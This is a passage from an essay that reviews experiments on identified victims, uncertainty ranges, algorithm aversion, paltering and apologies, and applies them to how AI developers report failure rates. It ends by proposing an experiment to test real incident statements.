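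In the first study, with 121 people, the researchers gave half the participants a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics. Without the lesson, those who read about Rokia gave an average of $2.83 and those who read the statistics gave $1.17. With the lesson, gifts to Rokia were lower, at $1.36, while gifts in response to the statistics hardly changed, at $1.26.

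Another of their studies combined the two kinds of information, which is closer to the choice a developer faces. Its 159 participants gave an average of $2.38 after reading about Rokia alone, $1.14 after the statistics alone and $1.43 after both. The statistics made the girl's story less moving, even though they showed that the problem was much bigger. If the same thing happens with AI failures, a company that answers a report of one death with figures about its millions of users could reduce people's concern without telling them anything about that death.

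However, the basic effect may not be real. Maier and colleagues (2024) repeated the key studies with hypothetical donations and found that people were no more generous to an identified victim. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists the attempt as failed on its *Sympathy and callousness* page. Hypothetical donations are an imperfect substitute for real ones, but the evidence from other experiments is also weak. Lee and Feeley (2016) combined 41 earlier results and found an average correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping. When Maier and colleagues reanalysed those results to allow for journals' preference for positive findings, the correlation fell to 0.002.

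So developers have little experimental support for the claim that a victim's story will overwhelm the public's judgement. Some stories do attract huge attention, but that could be because journalists and users choose the most striking ones, not because naming a victim strongly influences readers.

### What happens when a source admits uncertainty

A company may leave out a margin of error because it fears looking incompetent. van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this fear in four online experiments with 4,249 people in total. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers or global warming. The unemployment text put the number of jobless people in the UK at 1,484,000. Some participants also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and others read only that the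 number "could be somewhat higher or lower". They then rated their trust on seven-point scales:

| What people read (all topics combined) | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| The number alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| The number with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| The number with a vague warning | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range had no statistically significant effect on trust in the numbers or in their source, while the vague warning lowered both. Across all four experiments, the range did slightly lower trust in the numbers, by 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.55 for the vague warning. The range had almost no effect on trust in the source. People reacted in much the same way when the topic was immigration, which is politically contested, whatever their existing views on it.

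The researchers also ran a test on the live BBC News website in October 2019. Readers saw one of three versions of an article about unemployment, and 1,531 of them answered questions about it. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to a rate of 3.9% made the figure seem less certain but did not reduce trust in it or in the statisticians. The word "estimated" had no clear effect on how uncertain the figure seemed. OpenAI also used "estimated" to describe its reductions in bad answers, and the word may have had as little effect there.

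In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023), Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues repeated the test with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the Covid pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered the number's rated trustworthiness by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and adding a vague warning lowered it by 0.26. Only the vague warning significantly lowered the rating of the people who produced the number. In a second study, of 2,309 people in the UK, neither wording affected that rating.

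These results are encouraging for a developer that wants to publish an uncertain failure rate. OpenAI warned that its estimates of users in distress could change materially, which is closer to the vague warning than to a range. If the results apply here, OpenAI would have lost less trust by giving a range, and readers would have learned more.

The experiments are less encouraging about calibration, because people notice a range but, without context, seem to learn little from its width. In one of the 2020 experiments, some people saw a range half as wide as the original and others saw one twice as wide, yet both groups rated the number as about equally uncertain. In the Covid study, the 17% estimate had an upper limit of 34%, but trust in it barely changed. Van der Bles and colleagues point out that it is reasonable to trust a number less after learning that it is uncertain, so a small loss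 of trust is not a failure of communication.

An average can also hide opposite reactions. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that in earlier studies of environmental risks, between 25% and 49% of participants saw a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% saw it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. Kerr and colleagues also cite a study in which a range around predicted Covid deaths lowered people's general trust in scientists.

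This research is hard to apply to AI companies mainly because of who produces the numbers. BBC readers rated the statisticians' trustworthiness at 5.28 out of seven, and official statisticians gain nothing from a low unemployment rate. An AI developer benefits when its failure rate looks low, so readers may wonder whether it chose the range to suit itself.

### Watching a system make mistakes

In the five studies in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants saw a statistical model make forecasts, a person make them, both or neither. They then chose whether the model's or the person's future forecasts would determine their pay. Those who had seen the model make forecasts were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the person. People lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

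This is distrust in Lee and See's sense, because the participants gave up money by choosing a worse forecaster. The same reaction could lead someone who watches a video of one robotaxi crash to ride with a more dangerous human driver instead.

Logg (2019) notes that other researchers have sometimes cited the paper as evidence about how often people use algorithms in general, although it concerns what happens after people see an algorithm make a mistake. In Logg's own experiments, people often followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. So people may start with too much trust and then lose too much of it after an error.

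*Algorithm Aversion* also doesn't justify hiding failures. Its participants' alternative to the algorithm was clearly worse, and the researchers knew by how much. Nobody knows whether a person in distress who stops using a chatbot will turn to something better or worse. A company that hid the chatbot's failures would leave that person no way to compare it with the alternatives.

In large randomised experiments reported in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019), participants made predictions, saw a model's predictions and could then change their own. The model's stated accuracy and the accuracy participants observed both affected how often they switched to its answer and how much they said they trusted it. The effect of the stated accuracy also depended on the accuracy they observed.

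Users can reasonably judge from experience how often an AI makes common errors they can recognise, such as a wrong sports score, but even hundreds of good conversations can't rule out rare errors. Most incident statements concern failures that are rare or hard to spot, so users depend on what the developer publishes.

In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) showed people language models' answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, with explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. When the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the model's own confidence, people estimated its accuracy better and became better at telling right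 answers from wrong ones.

Unlike Anna, Ben has that improved ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Newer models may be more accurate or express doubt differently than the old ones in the study, but readers probably still mistake length for accuracy. The study also concerns single answers. Users can't learn from a failure rate in a blog post which of today's answers to doubt, although they can learn which kinds of question need more care.

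### Misleading truths, before and after exposure

Rogers and colleagues tested how paltering works in negotiations and how people judge it once they discover it. One of the paper's five authors, Francesca Gino, has faced allegations of fabricating data in other papers, which she denies. Three of her four co-authors say on Many Co-Authors' *Living #49* that, for this paper, she was involved in collecting data only for a survey of 184 executives; the fourth didn't know. The experiments below do not depend on that survey.

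In one experiment, 550 people imagined selling a used car that had twice failed to start. A buyer asked whether it had ever had problems. Some participants could either tell the truth or lie. Others could either tell the truth or palter, by saying that the car drove smoothly and had started the previous week in freezing weather. Lying gave them an 80% chance of a $1 bonus, compared with 60% for paltering and 30% for telling the truth. Even so, 71% of those who could palter did so, while 55% of those who could lie did. People rated the palter as much more ethical than the lie.

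In a face-to-face experiment, 80 students each tried to sell a piece of land to a buyer who was secretly working for the researchers. The land was worth more for commercial development, so the sellers asked about the buyer's plans. Some buyers told the truth, that they planned commercial development, and some lied. Others paltered by saying that they had only ever developed residential property. The researchers later revealed the truth to everyone:

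| Buyer's answer | Lowest price the seller would accept | Sellers who thought the plan was commercial | Buyer's honesty once the truth was out (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | $53.6 million | 92% | 6.0 |
| Palter | $46.5 million | 8% | 3.0 |
| Lie | $45.2 million | 3% | 2.3 |

The palter misled sellers almost as effectively as the lie, and it badly damaged the buyer's reputation once sellers found out. An online version with 155 participants gave similar results, with trust in the buyer rated 3.5 out of seven after an honest answer, 2.5 after a palter and 2.2 after a lie. The researchers conclude that palterers fare no better than liars once exposed, but their samples are too small to establish that. In both studies people trusted the exposed palterer slightly more than the liar, though the online participants were no more willing to negotiate again with the palterer than with the liar.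 The studies show much more clearly that exposed paltering harms a buyer's reputation compared with telling the truth.

Before the truth came out, sellers trusted all three kinds of buyer about equally. A company that surveyed its users after publishing a misleading statistic might therefore find their trust intact and conclude that it had communicated well.

People who palter think their behaviour is more ethical than their targets do, so a company's staff may misjudge how readers will react to a selective figure. People also judge a palter more harshly when it answers a direct question, which suggests that a company risks more by giving a journalist a true but evasive answer than by putting the same sentence in a blog post. However, the participants in these experiments were negotiating over money with one other person. Readers of an incident statement can't question the company in the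 same way, and many will never hear a correction.

### Apologies and early disclosure

Whether an apology restores more trust than a denial depends on the accusation. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, showed people a job applicant accused of filing an incorrect tax return for a client. An apology restored more trust than a denial when the applicant was accused of incompetence, but less when the accusation was dishonesty. If evidence of guilt emerged afterwards, though, an apology had been the better response to the accusation of dishonesty too.

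These results give companies a reason to describe failures as mistakes of competence. That description may well be true, and the bugs in Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude do appear to have been honest mistakes. But readers should want evidence for it, because an apology can restore trust without making the system safer.

Companies can also gain by disclosing a problem before anyone else does, which researchers call "stealing thunder". In an experiment by Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen (*Stealing Thunder*, 2005), people rated an organisation as more credible when it broke the news of its own crisis than when another party did. Those who found the organisation more credible also saw the crisis as less severe.

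It is fair to give a company credit for disclosing a failure, since that is some evidence that it will do so again. But the failure is just as severe whoever announces it, so early disclosure can lead people to judge the company more accurately and the failure less accurately. Early disclosure is still worth encouraging, because people might otherwise never hear of the failure, but it makes an accurate account of the harm more important.

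### O'Neill's argument for checkable trustworthiness

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues in *A Question of Trust*, her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, that it is a mistake to aim for more trust, because trust is valuable only when people place it in those who deserve it. Trusting a dishonest or incompetent person is foolish, so a campaign to "restore trust" could succeed and leave everyone worse off. Kerr and colleagues draw a related distinction between trustworthiness, which is a property of the communicator, and trust, which is something the audience does.

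An organisation can't control whether others trust it. O'Neill concludes that it should try to be trustworthy and give people usable evidence that it is. That evidence has to be about the specific things people trust it to do, since it makes sense to trust a schoolteacher to teach a class but not to fly a plane.

She doubts that transparency is enough. An organisation can publish a great deal that no outsider can understand or verify, which may leave people more confused. She thinks deception damages trust more than secrecy does. Her remedy is to give people information they can assess for themselves and real chances to question the source. In a 2013 talk she gave the example of a shop that lets customers return goods without explanation. This policy makes the shop vulnerable to its customers, which is better evidence of good faith than a promise.

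Well-placed trust in a failure rate requires that somebody independent can check it, that they are free to publish what they find, and that the public can see they have that freedom. It doesn't require everyone to check, which hardly anyone has the time or skill to do. Few people will download Waymo's crash data, and no member of the public can read ChatGPT's conversations. The Center for Countering Digital Hate met part of this standard when it published the sample size and definition behind its estimate for Grok's images, because critics could then see how much the total depended on counting swimwear. Google's rate of one in 7 million did not meet the standard, because outsiders had neither the definition nor the count.

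O'Neill's argument also reveals a gap in the experiments on uncertainty. They show that publishing a range does little harm to a source's reputation, but a dishonest source could publish a range too. A range doesn't make people's trust better placed unless they can find out whether it is right.

### How to test a real incident statement

None of these experiments used an AI developer's incident statement. A good test would need a case in which the truth later became known, such as Anthropic's routing bug of August 2025. Researchers could show one group the status notice, which called the affected share of requests "a small percentage". A second group could see the initial share given later, 0.8%, and a third could see both that figure and the peak of 16%. Each person would estimate how many of every 100 Claude Code users had received at least one misrouted message. The answer is about 30,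 so the researchers could measure how far off each group's estimates were. Half the participants could read the statement without Anthropic's name, to separate the effect of the wording from the effect of their opinions of the company.

A second part could test reliance using two invented chatbots. After a fix, one chatbot's rate of bad answers falls from 60% to 21% and the other's from 10% to 3.5%, so both developers can announce 65% fewer bad answers. Some participants would read only that announcement, some would also see the rates before and after the fix, and some would see the rates with ranges. Participants would then go through a series of the chatbot's answers, accepting each one or paying a small fee to check it, and would earn a bonus for ending up with correct answers.

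The main result would be the difference in reliance between the two chatbots, not the average. People who read only "65% fewer" should rely on both equally, because they can't tell them apart. A better statement would make people check the worse chatbot more often. With about 200 people in each of the six groups, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit if publishing the rates widened the gap in reliance by 0.4 standard deviations.

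Finally, the researchers would reveal each chatbot's full record and ask participants again how much they trust the developer, as Rogers and colleagues did with their buyers. If trust falls sharply among people who read one version and holds steady among those who read another, the first version probably misled its readers. A developer could run a similar test on its own website, as the BBC did, as long as every version included the information users needed to stay safe.
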